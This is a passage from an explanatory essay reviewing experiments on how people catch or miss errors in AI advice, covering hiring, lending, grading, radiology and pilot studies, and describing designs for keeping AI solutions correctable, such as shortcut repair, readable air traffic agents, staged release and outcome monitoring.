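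In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, one of the explanation experiments described earlier, participants who saw no explanations overrode 40% of the wrong advice and about 30% of the right advice. They overrode the system fairly often, but only slightly more often when it was wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of less than 0.3.

### Biased advice on hiring and lending

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of one of the largest experiments with professionals, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, then received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI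 used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" AI received neither characteristic.

That summer, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how the chosen person had performed. A third of the participants had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic, so those who had it could see that being a woman or an Italian had lowered a grade.

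The Commission has described the outcome in two ways that seem to conflict. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) said that people "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) said they were "just as likely to follow advice" whether or not the AI was fair. The full report shows that both are true. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, participants chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The second statement means that this rate was about the same for the fair and unfair AIs, not that people usually followed either one.

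Participants lost money by ignoring the advice. Recruiters with the generic AI chose people who had solved an average of 59.9 sums, while the people it recommended had solved an average of 64.8. Following the fair AI would also have earned recruiters more, but the gain would have been smaller. The AIs' advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers did not test their models on a separate set of applicants.

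*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports algorithm aversion and no automation bias. The professionals in the experiment did often reject advice, but they did not single out the discriminatory advice. The generic AI still shifted their choices towards men and Germans. Although the researchers had told them that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, they followed it as often as the fair one and rated it just as fair.

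In a second large experiment, people followed the AI far more often. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified: two White men and two men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth lacked the qualifications and was there to check that participants were paying attention. Participants who left him out had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

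Participants first chose candidates without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Without AI or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant preference for either group. With severely biased advice, they favoured the same group as the AI about 90% of the time for well-paid, high-status jobs and about 85% of the time for low-status jobs. With moderately biased advice, their choices matched the AI's almost exactly. For example, an AI that favoured White candidates for high-status jobs in 74% of cases led participants to favour them in 75%.

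The study compared choices made with and without advice, so it is strong evidence that the recommendations changed people's choices. It is weaker evidence that participants overlooked mistakes, because each recommended candidate was qualified and accepting both was a sensible way to fill two of the three places. The harm appears only when many people accept such recommendations, and each participant saw just one severely biased list. Like the benefits officer in the earlier example, a recruiter in that position sees too few cases to notice a pattern.

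The equal qualifications probably also explain much of the difference between 55% and 90%. Wilson's participants had little else to separate the candidates, so a recommendation could decide their choice. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and they had just stated which of these they cared about. They were also working in their own field, while most of Wilson's participants had little or no hiring experience.

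Some of Wilson's participants took an implicit association test before screening the CVs. The test, which employers use in bias training, measures how quickly someone pairs words or pictures, here related to race and social status. Participants who took it first made choices about 13% less in line with stereotypes, such as choosing more Black candidates for high-status jobs, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. A University of Washington news release described the result less cautiously than the paper, saying that bias "dropped 13%". The test may have helped, but the evidence is too weak for employers to rely on it to protect applicants from a biased system.

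### The same mark from a colleague or a machine

People may overlook an error because it came from a machine, or because they have already been given an answer. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece that separated these causes. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had.

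The mark was always wrong. It was too low in the harsh version, where the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8, and too high in the lenient version, where the student had one right and deserved 2. Teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so they needed only simple arithmetic to find the fair mark. They then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
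|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

For the harsh mark, the AI label made teachers' final marks less fair. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the estimated effect was 0.3 points, or 22% of the distance under the "colleague" label. For the lenient mark, the difference between labels could easily be due to chance.

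This is unusually clear evidence of automation bias, because only the label differed and the evidence against the mark was on the page. But the label accounts for only a small part of the problem. Teachers who believed that a colleague had made the mistake still ended up 1.4 or 1.9 points off on average, compared with 3 points for a teacher who changed nothing. Some teachers may have disagreed that the fair mark was exactly 8 or 2, although the result held when the researchers moved that benchmark by a point.

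The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had a higher degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and their colleagues were uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who know technology well will supervise it better.

The teachers generally rated the marker less favourably when they believed it was a machine, yet they corrected less of its overly harsh marking. Similarly, Wilson and colleagues found that participants who called the recommendations poor were still strongly influenced by severe bias in favour of non-White candidates for high-status jobs. In the European experiment, how much people said they relied on the AI did not predict how often they followed it. An organisation that surveys its staff about their trust in a system will therefore learn little about whether they catch its errors.

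### When checking makes people more confident

An operator who doubts a solution can look into it, but the search may be skewed by confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this tendency in people who judged answers from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

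In one of their two studies, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could then research the claims online. Half also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check the answer. Both groups became more confident in the answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong. Having time to investigate, as planners do and controllers don't, therefore does not guarantee that people will find the error.

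The other study gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers, on which the model was right 75% of the time. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. Because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, a gain of 6 percentage points on those would disappear if people also rejected enough of its right answers to lose 2 points on the rest. The arguments may have increased people's readiness to disagree more than their ability to tell when they should.

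The result is still useful where wrong solutions do far more damage than needless overrides. It also comes from people without specialist knowledge of the subject, who had little basis for questioning the model's explanation.

Biased advice can mislead people even on an easy task. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants sorted patterns of dark and light cells with help from an AI that was wrong about one kind of pattern. They misclassified that kind more often than people without help, and made almost no errors on the others. In a later experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who were warned reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of people who were not. Participants who accepted the biased advice more readily also tended to find the AI more helpful.

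### Deliberately wrong advice in medicine

Medical experiments are useful here because researchers usually know the right diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

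| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first row shows that the inexperienced radiologists could barely tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They abandoned about 20% of the right suggestions and replaced about 20% of the wrong ones with the correct rating. The very experienced radiologists abandoned right suggestions slightly less often, but corrected more than twice as many wrong ones. Experience seems to have made them better at telling the two apart, not just more inclined to disagree. Even so, they failed to give the correct rating in more than half of the cases with wrong advice.

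*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports a similar pattern in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than with no advice. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. This is a problem for unfamiliar solutions, which are hard to check.

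Other researchers have used mistakes a model made by itself. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors first diagnosed patients with rare blood diseases unaided, then saw a language model's answer, and then its reasoning. When the answer was misleading, the doctors' diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and reading the reasoning did not help. The doctors also tended to give these answers low ratings, so some apparently sensed a problem but could not find the right diagnosis. The size of the effect is very uncertain.

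The most encouraging result comes from a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model from Google, in complex heart disease. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented statements) in 6.5% of its responses, though the true rate may be higher because they could report only what they noticed. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists who worked with the model identified most hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall than those made without it.

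These cardiologists could check the model's output against the heart scan report and see whether an abnormality it listed was absent from the report. They also described many of the hallucinations as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had no such reference, so they could check a suspicious rating for a mammogram only by judging the same image again. People seem to catch errors best when they can compare a claim with a record, and a solution built on a shortcut may contain no false claim to check.

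### From experiments to daily work

These percentages may not hold in a workplace. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. A system with that error rate probably wouldn't stay in use, and radiologists would soon learn to distrust it. If only 2% of suggestions are wrong, errors are so rare that people may stop looking for them, as Bainbridge feared. A half-hour experiment cannot reproduce months of reliable service followed by one failure.

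The participants also had little at stake, since their choices affected no real patients and nobody lost a job over a missed error. Real responsibility might make people more careful, but it can also push them to follow the system, because a doctor who wrongly overrides a program has more to explain than one who followed it. The 13 participants whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

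*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most trials of diagnostic AI also use written cases. The writer of such a case has already chosen the relevant facts, but a doctor seeing a patient has to gather them and may stop when the system offers an answer.

Two deployed systems described earlier give some idea of how much people correct in practice. One British controller estimated that at least half of a tool's conflict alerts were false. That implies an override rate of 50% or more, although an alert only flags a possible conflict and does not propose a solution. In the US health programme, doctors corrected very little. Their choices moved Black patients' share of enrolment only about a tenth of the way from what random selection would give to what selection by predicted health would give.

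The difference fits the experiments, because controllers can check an alert against the traffic, while the doctors had nothing comparable to check a score against.

Neither figure measures people's ability to catch wrong outputs, and neither do the acceptance rates in the controller experiments. To measure that ability at work, an organisation has to find out afterwards which solutions were wrong, checking even those that nobody questioned.

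### Do overrides do more harm than good?

If people miss many errors and also reject good advice, letting them override the system may lower accuracy. In the first example, suppose that every needless override replaces a right solution with a wrong one, and every good override corrects a wrong one. The system alone is right in 980 of 1,000 cases. The reviewer makes 98 needless overrides and 14 good ones, so the number of right solutions falls to 980 − 98 + 14 = 896.

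A good deal of evidence supports this objection. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise the results, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding people usually lowered performance when the AI was better, though the combination tended to beat both when the people were better. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so cases where the AI is better have probably become more common.

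In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own opinions, although both came partly from the same image. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI advice.

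Accuracy, however, counts every mistake equally. Let L be the harm from a wrong solution that stands and l the harm from a needless override. The reviewer's 14 good overrides are worth their 98 needless ones if

14L > 98l, or L > 7l.

For the advice about C, accepting a bad advisory does far more than seven times the harm of refusing a good one, so this override is worth keeping even if most uses are needless. But if L were more than 49 times l, overriding every solution would be better than accepting every one, and a service with only those two choices should not use the system.

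An organisation has good reason to stop reviewers from overriding individual decisions when a needless override does about as much harm as a missed error and the reviewer has no information that the system lacks. It also needs recent evidence that the system does the right task better than the reviewer in the setting where it is used. Sorting routine documents might qualify, but the health-cost algorithm and the system in the timetable example would not have. The organisation would still be responsible for monitoring the system and able to stop it.

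Improving the override makes more sense when people have information that the system lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did better when they received information about the patient's circumstances, which the AI did not have. A controller may likewise have heard that a procedure ended last month. Such information gives the reviewer a basis for telling a bad solution from a good one, and the problem is how to make better use of it.

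People may also be able to learn, but *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies behind Vaccaro's results and found that most had given participants little chance to do so. Joint performance was somewhat better in studies where participants were told how their decisions had turned out. Explanations were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback and worse results when they didn't. The studies differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that feedback works, but it is a reason to run an experiment. The average in the meta-analysis may therefore be a poor guide to what trained operators could achieve.

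A compromise is to let the system decide some cases and people decide the rest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) develops a method for dividing cases this way and tests it on online fact-checking. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement, and put in less effort when the AI was confident. Someone who rejects the AI's good advice in one case can therefore still barely check its bad advice in another.

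Automating only the cases in which the system is most confident saves effort where people add least, but it doesn't protect against shortcuts, because a system can be most confident when the wrong feature it relies on is strongest. The X-ray model became far more certain of COVID-19 when researchers changed only the marker at the edge of the image. If the most confident cases were automated, a doctor might never see that patient's scan.

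## Designs that keep solutions open to correction

The surest way to protect that patient is to stop the X-ray model from relying on the marker before any hospital uses it. Engineers have methods for this, but these methods miss some faults. Other designs are meant to make the remaining faults easier to see, limit their harm, or give the operator another plan in time to use it.

### Repairing shortcuts before use

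Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the records, so in the timetable example it favoured the hour of day (95% right) over the status reading (90%). Suppose the engineers split the records into those where the hour predicts the correct turn and those where it predicts the wrong one. A rule based on the hour gets everything right in the first group and everything wrong in the second, while a rule based on the status reading gets 90% right in both.

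One repair method, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error in whichever group the model serves worst. If E₁ to Eₖ are the model's average errors in the k groups, training looks for the model with the smallest value of

max(E₁, E₂, …, Eₖ).

By this standard, the hour scores 0% and the status reading scores 90%, so training picks the status reading. In practice, the method keeps increasing the weight of the groups where the model does badly.

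A quicker method retrains only the last layer of a neural network, which weighs the features extracted by earlier layers. It assumes that the network has also learned the reliable feature but gives it too little weight. The engineers would take, from 10,000 timetable records, the 500 in which the hour predicted the wrong result and 500 in which it predicted the right one. The hour is right only half the time in this balanced set, so the retrained layer should favour the status reading.

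Someone can form these groups only if they already suspect that the hour is a spurious cue. Two explanation-based methods have the same limitation, because they also require a suspected cue. In both, engineers compare the network's internal values for images with and without the cue and find the direction in which those values differ. They can then remove the component along that direction from the internal values for every image, or retrain the network with a penalty for reacting to it.

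A third explanation-based method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand. A program makes counterfactual versions of each image, and an expert judges them. For example, a model that detects smiles might switch to "smiling" when only a watermark in the corner has become darker. The expert would label the altered picture "not smiling", and the engineers would add it to the training data as a counterexample to the shortcut.

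In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender compared these five methods on image classifiers with known shortcuts. To make the task hard, they limited most datasets to 1,000 images for training and validation, and the smallest groups had eight training images and two for choosing between models. One uncorrected model, trained to classify the brightness of a small square, scored 97.5% on ordinary validation images. It scored 51.1% when every group was equally large, because it had relied on the background.

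The table shows three of the nine comparisons. Each figure is the average of a model's accuracy in four groups, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Needed in advance | Smiles (cue: watermark) | Cancer in tissue (cue: hospital's colour tint) | Maturity of ovarian follicles (cue: size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Nothing | 51.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Retrain the last layer | Some images from every group, labelled by group | 57.5% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
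| Favour the worst-served group | The group of every image | 56.3% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| Remove the cue's direction | Some images labelled for the cue | 65.9% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| Penalise reliance on the cue | Some images labelled for the cue | 68.7% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| Add judged counterfactuals | A reliable judge | 79.6% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

The counterfactual method performed best in six of the nine comparisons. But after this repair, the smile detector was still only 51% accurate in its worst group. On the tissue images in the table, the method did not improve average accuracy, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42% to 36%. The researchers could not find the cause, partly because it takes an expert to judge whether an altered picture of tissue is realistic.

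These results depend on the researchers knowing the groups. They also tried to discover the groups with a tool that uses heatmaps to cluster images the model handles in the same way. This worked reliably only for the squares. On some tissue images, the tool missed the colour tint and instead picked out a black bar that happened to cover part of a few pictures. Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for, and doubt that someone without that knowledge could have reproduced even their better results.

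The counterfactual method avoids group labels, but it needs a judge who does not share the model's error. The study used a second model, trained on balanced data, in place of a human expert. An organisation that had such data could have trained its system on them instead. Human judges would have considerable work, because the program made four altered versions of each image, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000.

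Repair directly addresses the first premise of the risk, that systems base their solutions on the wrong feature or on biased data. It does much less to correct biased labels. If the records misstate who is ill, balancing them by group leaves the error in place, and someone has to choose a better label, as the makers of the US health algorithm did.

### Plans made of readable parts

Developers can build a system from rules that controllers recognise instead of repairing a learned rule. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, by Paul Kent, George De Ath and colleagues, describes one such system, Agent Mallard. It is meant for airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes, each with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side. Aircraft stay within 1 nautical mile of their lane, so two aircraft in the outer lanes, which are 7 miles apart, keep the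 required 5-mile separation even if they drift towards each other.

This structure greatly reduces the number of choices. A controller who may turn aircraft freely has 72 possible headings, in steps of 5 degrees, and about 20 levels. Mallard chooses between a few lanes, levels and speeds.

Mallard starts with the most efficient plan for each aircraft and simulates the next hour of traffic, including changes in the wind, slow responses from pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. If two aircraft would come too close, it classifies the conflict by their headings, their speeds and whether they are climbing or descending. It then works through a ranked list of standard manoeuvres. For a head-on conflict, the first is to move both aircraft into parallel lanes.

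After each change, Mallard simulates the whole sector again, because solving one conflict can create another. It can combine up to three changes and backtracks when a combination fails. With five manoeuvres to try at every step, it would check at most 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 revised plans. It accepts the first plan that is safe for all aircraft. If none is, it sends the two conflicting aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller.

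The bad advice to slow C would fail this check because A and B would still converge in the simulation, unless the simulator also assumed that B would descend early. A controller could also see which conflict each instruction is meant to solve. Mallard therefore addresses two problems: operators cannot see what a solution depends on, and the solution may be one they would never consider.

However, this design would probably make Mallard miss the good version of the plan too. Moving A and B into parallel lanes solves their conflict, so the search would stop there without checking whether A could climb if C slowed down. Kent and colleagues accept that Mallard invents no new kinds of manoeuvre and that its first safe plan may not be the best. A less constrained optimiser such as Falcon can search for better paths, but its solutions are less like the techniques controllers are taught. Mallard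 is also unsuited to storms that force many aircraft off their routes, and it may be unable to handle dense clusters of traffic.

The evidence so far is limited. British controllers who went through examples with the researchers found the agent's logic broadly familiar, and early tests covered a few simple training exercises. The researchers have built prototype displays, including one for training that lets controllers replay step by step how the agent resolved a conflict. During live traffic, controllers would by default see only the planned paths, alerts and proposed instructions, because the full reasoning would take too much of their attention. Researchers have not yet measured whether either display helps controllers catch a bad plan.

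### Several options instead of one answer

Mallard still presents a finished plan. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that for many serious decisions a system should not recommend anything. He imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you propose and then gives evidence for and against it. When Miller described them at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

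Miller calls the second approach "evaluative AI". The system may narrow the options to a manageable set, but it gives the evidence for and against each one and leaves the decision to the person. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies this to skin cancer with a tool that shows which features of an image count for or against each diagnosis. Miller argues that without a recommendation, people have nothing to follow blindly and are less likely to fix on one answer. He intends the approach for infrequent decisions where people have time to explore the options, so it does not suit a controller with a conflict a few minutes away.

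Power grids are a better fit. When a line is about to overload, engineers can redirect the current at little cost by changing how lines connect inside substations. There are so many possible combinations that engineers have relied largely on experience and on testing changes in a simulator. GridOptions, the tool in the control room of the grid operator TenneT, searches for a set of plans that are both good and different from one another. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it as an application of Miller's idea.

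A list of alternative plans gives operators something to compare an unfamiliar solution with. It also saves time when they intervene, because an engineer who rejects one plan already has others available. However, all the plans come from the same forecast and the same model of the grid. If the forecast is wrong, every plan may be wrong in the same way, and the variety would make the list look more reliable than it is.

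*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that GridOptions showed that even simple switching plans could reduce line congestion by 10–20%. The tool covered only eight substations in a small part of the Dutch grid, and it was so slow that engineers could use it only for the following day. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) tests a search on two European grids and aims for a total run time under 15 minutes. Neither the congestion figure nor a faster search shows whether engineers reject more bad plans when they see several.

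Experiments on that question have had mixed results. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, gave people 20 survey-style facts about each of four individuals and asked them to estimate how likely it was that each earned more than the median income. Some participants worked alone, while others received a recommendation, evidence for and against, or both. In the version closest to Miller's proposal, participants had to click a button to see the evidence. This group did not make significantly better estimates, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

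An earlier experiment by Le and colleagues, which Kornowicz describes, found that evidence without a recommendation did improve decisions and took no extra time. Participants sorted houses into three price bands using six features, and they saw some of the evidence without asking for it. Either difference could explain the better result, since people may ignore evidence they have to request and may give up when there are 20 features rather than six.

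Both experiments used everyday judgements, and grid engineers may be more willing to study the evidence. But that takes effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* notes that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. The evidence can also reflect a shortcut the model has learned. Kornowicz derived the arguments from the model's feature attributions, so if a model relied on the hour of day, the hour would have appeared as evidence for its plan.

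### Supporting pilots before they decide

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea on 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot had to choose another airport after an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of the destination. All had a table showing the runways, weather and fuel for nearby airports. One group received nothing else. A second group received up to three recommended airports once the emergency began. A third saw coloured hints about possible problems, such as a wet runway, both during the normal flight and in the emergency, but received no recommendations. The fourth group had hints during the normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

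When Hamburg airport closed, the system recommended Hanover but did not account for the many other flights that would also divert there. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

| Support | Pilots who fell into the trap |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints throughout the flight | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

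Only the increase from one pilot to six was statistically significant, and with eight pilots in each group, the order of the three AI versions could be due to chance. Two of the pilots given recommendations avoided the trap by thinking of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside and generated their own options. This fits the idea that people catch a system's omissions more easily when they start from the situation rather than the system's answer.

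The hints also caused trouble because the system marked slightly wet runways in red. Pilots knew that the wetness hardly mattered, but several found the colour hard to ignore and leaned towards Hanover. The system therefore still influenced some pilots' decisions without making a recommendation.

Recommendations did not save time compared with hints. After the engine failure, pilots with hints decided about 99 seconds faster than pilots with only the table, those with recommendations about 85 seconds faster, and those with both 119 seconds faster. In the medical emergency, pilots with both decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level. Pilots who had already planned for an urgent landing could use the recommendation as confirmation, while the others had to check it first.

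In interviews, 17 pilots found the recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the hints. Thirty of the 32 most valued having the relevant information in one place, which even the version without AI gave them.

Support during normal flight helps operators form a plan of their own before an emergency. It seems useful for air traffic control, since the controller in the earlier calculation saved 20 seconds by already having a backup plan. But it works only if the preparation fits the emergency. When Hamburg airport closed, pilots who had prepared for an urgent landing got little use from their plans, because they had plenty of time and needed an airport with good connections.

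### A short list and a gradual release

Designers can also restrict what a system may propose. Suppose a health service lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor who reviews its choice will know every drug on the list, and a wrong choice should do less harm than a wrong pill for a heart condition. However, the AI cannot help a patient who needs anything else.

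The service could also loosen supervision in stages. A doctor might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then check a weekly sample. The doctor could stop a bad prescription in the first stage, but by the second the patient might already be using the treatment, so the review could only correct the mistake.

If doctors find no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, since a system with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of producing 100 faultless cases. After 500 faultless cases, the same upper limit falls to about 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance among the first 500.

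Even these limits assume that the doctor recognises every error and that later patients resemble the first ones. A shortcut might cause no trouble until the service reaches a different age group or uses a different camera. A well-designed schedule would return to full review after any such change or system update.

The short list addresses the third premise by ruling out solutions the doctor does not know. Staged release addresses the fourth by giving a person the time and power to stop early mistakes. It also takes a lot of doctors' time at the start, which is manageable for acne but would be harder for a service with thousands of urgent cases a day.

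### An exam before authority

Air traffic controllers must pass exams before they receive authority over real aircraft, and Project Bluebird applies the same principle to its agents. Carvell and colleagues reproduced about 30 practice exercises from the British training course for developers to use as often as they like, but withheld the exam exercises, as the college does with its trainees. Instructors grade each half-hour run on a four-point scale and explain their grades in writing. A certified assessor then decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each subject, and it must be satisfactory in all of them to pass.

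| Subject | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling technique | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither agent has passed, but the written comments were useful. In January the assessor noted that three aircraft under Hawk's control had missed the levels agreed with neighbouring sectors. The developers changed Hawk's rules, and in August every aircraft reached its agreed level. They also made Hawk look for conflicts earlier after the assessor criticised its short-term plans.

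An exam counters the first premise by revealing faults before the system has any authority. It can reveal a fault whose cause nobody understands, as long as the fault shows in the traffic. Exams require expert time and fresh material. If developers revise an agent in response to an exam, they need new exercises to tell whether it controls traffic better or only handles the old ones better.

A pass would also mean less for an agent than for a trainee. Instructors can assume that a person who handles three exercises well will notice if a procedure changes, because people who have taken the course share much common sense. A trained system might pass because the exam traffic contains the same coincidences as its training records. An exam meant to reveal shortcuts should therefore include exercises that break familiar patterns, for example by withdrawing a local procedure and changing nothing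 else. The current exam also leaves out the human factors that trainees are graded on, such as resilience after a mistake.

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment containing general technical specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. The notice is a draft for comment and is not binding. Such specifications could require evidence that a system is safe, but someone would still have to write the exercises that reveal whether it relies on an old traffic pattern.

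### Monitoring outcomes across many cases

A system that passes testing can fail later, when a timetable or a procedure changes. An organisation can detect this by checking a random sample of solutions, including ones that nobody questioned, against what turned out to be right.

A sudden failure is easy to detect. In the timetable example, accuracy fell from 95% to 50% when the air force changed its hours. Suppose engineers check 20 solutions a week and investigate if at least four are wrong. While the system is 95% accurate, they would get a false alarm in about 1.6% of weeks, or less than once a year. After the change, they would have a 99.9% chance of an alarm in the first full week.

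A failure confined to a rare kind of case can have little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose the shortcut affects only 2% of flights and lowers accuracy on them from 95% to 45%. Overall accuracy then drops by one percentage point, to 94%, and engineers would need to check about 3,900 solutions for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If they monitored those flights separately, they would need to check only 20, although collecting that many would take about 1,000 flights. They would also have to know which flights to separate, and the same difficulty limits most methods of repair.

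Monitoring addresses a part of the second premise that displaying a single case cannot, because gaps between groups appear only across many cases. But the organisation has to measure the right outcome. A weekly check against patients' costs would have missed the bias in the US health algorithm, while a check against their illnesses would have revealed it.

It is hardest to establish whether a solution was correct when operators refuse it. An air traffic service could replay such cases in a simulator overnight and record whether the refused plan would have kept the aircraft apart. After some months, these results would show how often the system's unfamiliar advice is right, a record that controllers lack. The results would still depend on assumptions about pilots and wind, and they would come too late to help the first controller who met the problem.

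### The untested case

No study in this section tested its design on the full problem, in which a trained system has learned a shortcut, its advice is unlike anything the operator would consider, and the operator has only minutes to find an alternative. Delzer and Bender repaired classifiers without operators. Zhang's pilots faced a bad recommendation, but it came from a scoring formula the researchers tuned by hand, and Hanover was a familiar place to land. The Bluebird instructors graded agents without having to take over from them.

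An experiment could combine these conditions by having controllers handle simulated traffic with a system trained on real records from before a change in procedure. Most of the unfamiliar plans it suggested would be good, but some would be bad. Half the controllers would use an ordinary display, and half would use one of the designs above. The researchers would count how many bad plans each group replaced before the deadline for deciding, and how many good plans it rejected.

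Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose controllers replace half of the bad plans in time with the ordinary display and 70% with a better design. By the formula used earlier for benefit refusals, the researchers would need about 90 bad plans for each display. Controllers may become suspicious after their first bad plan, so only that one would resemble a surprise at work. With one bad plan per controller, the experiment would need about 180 controllers, more than five times the 34 who took part in MAHALO.
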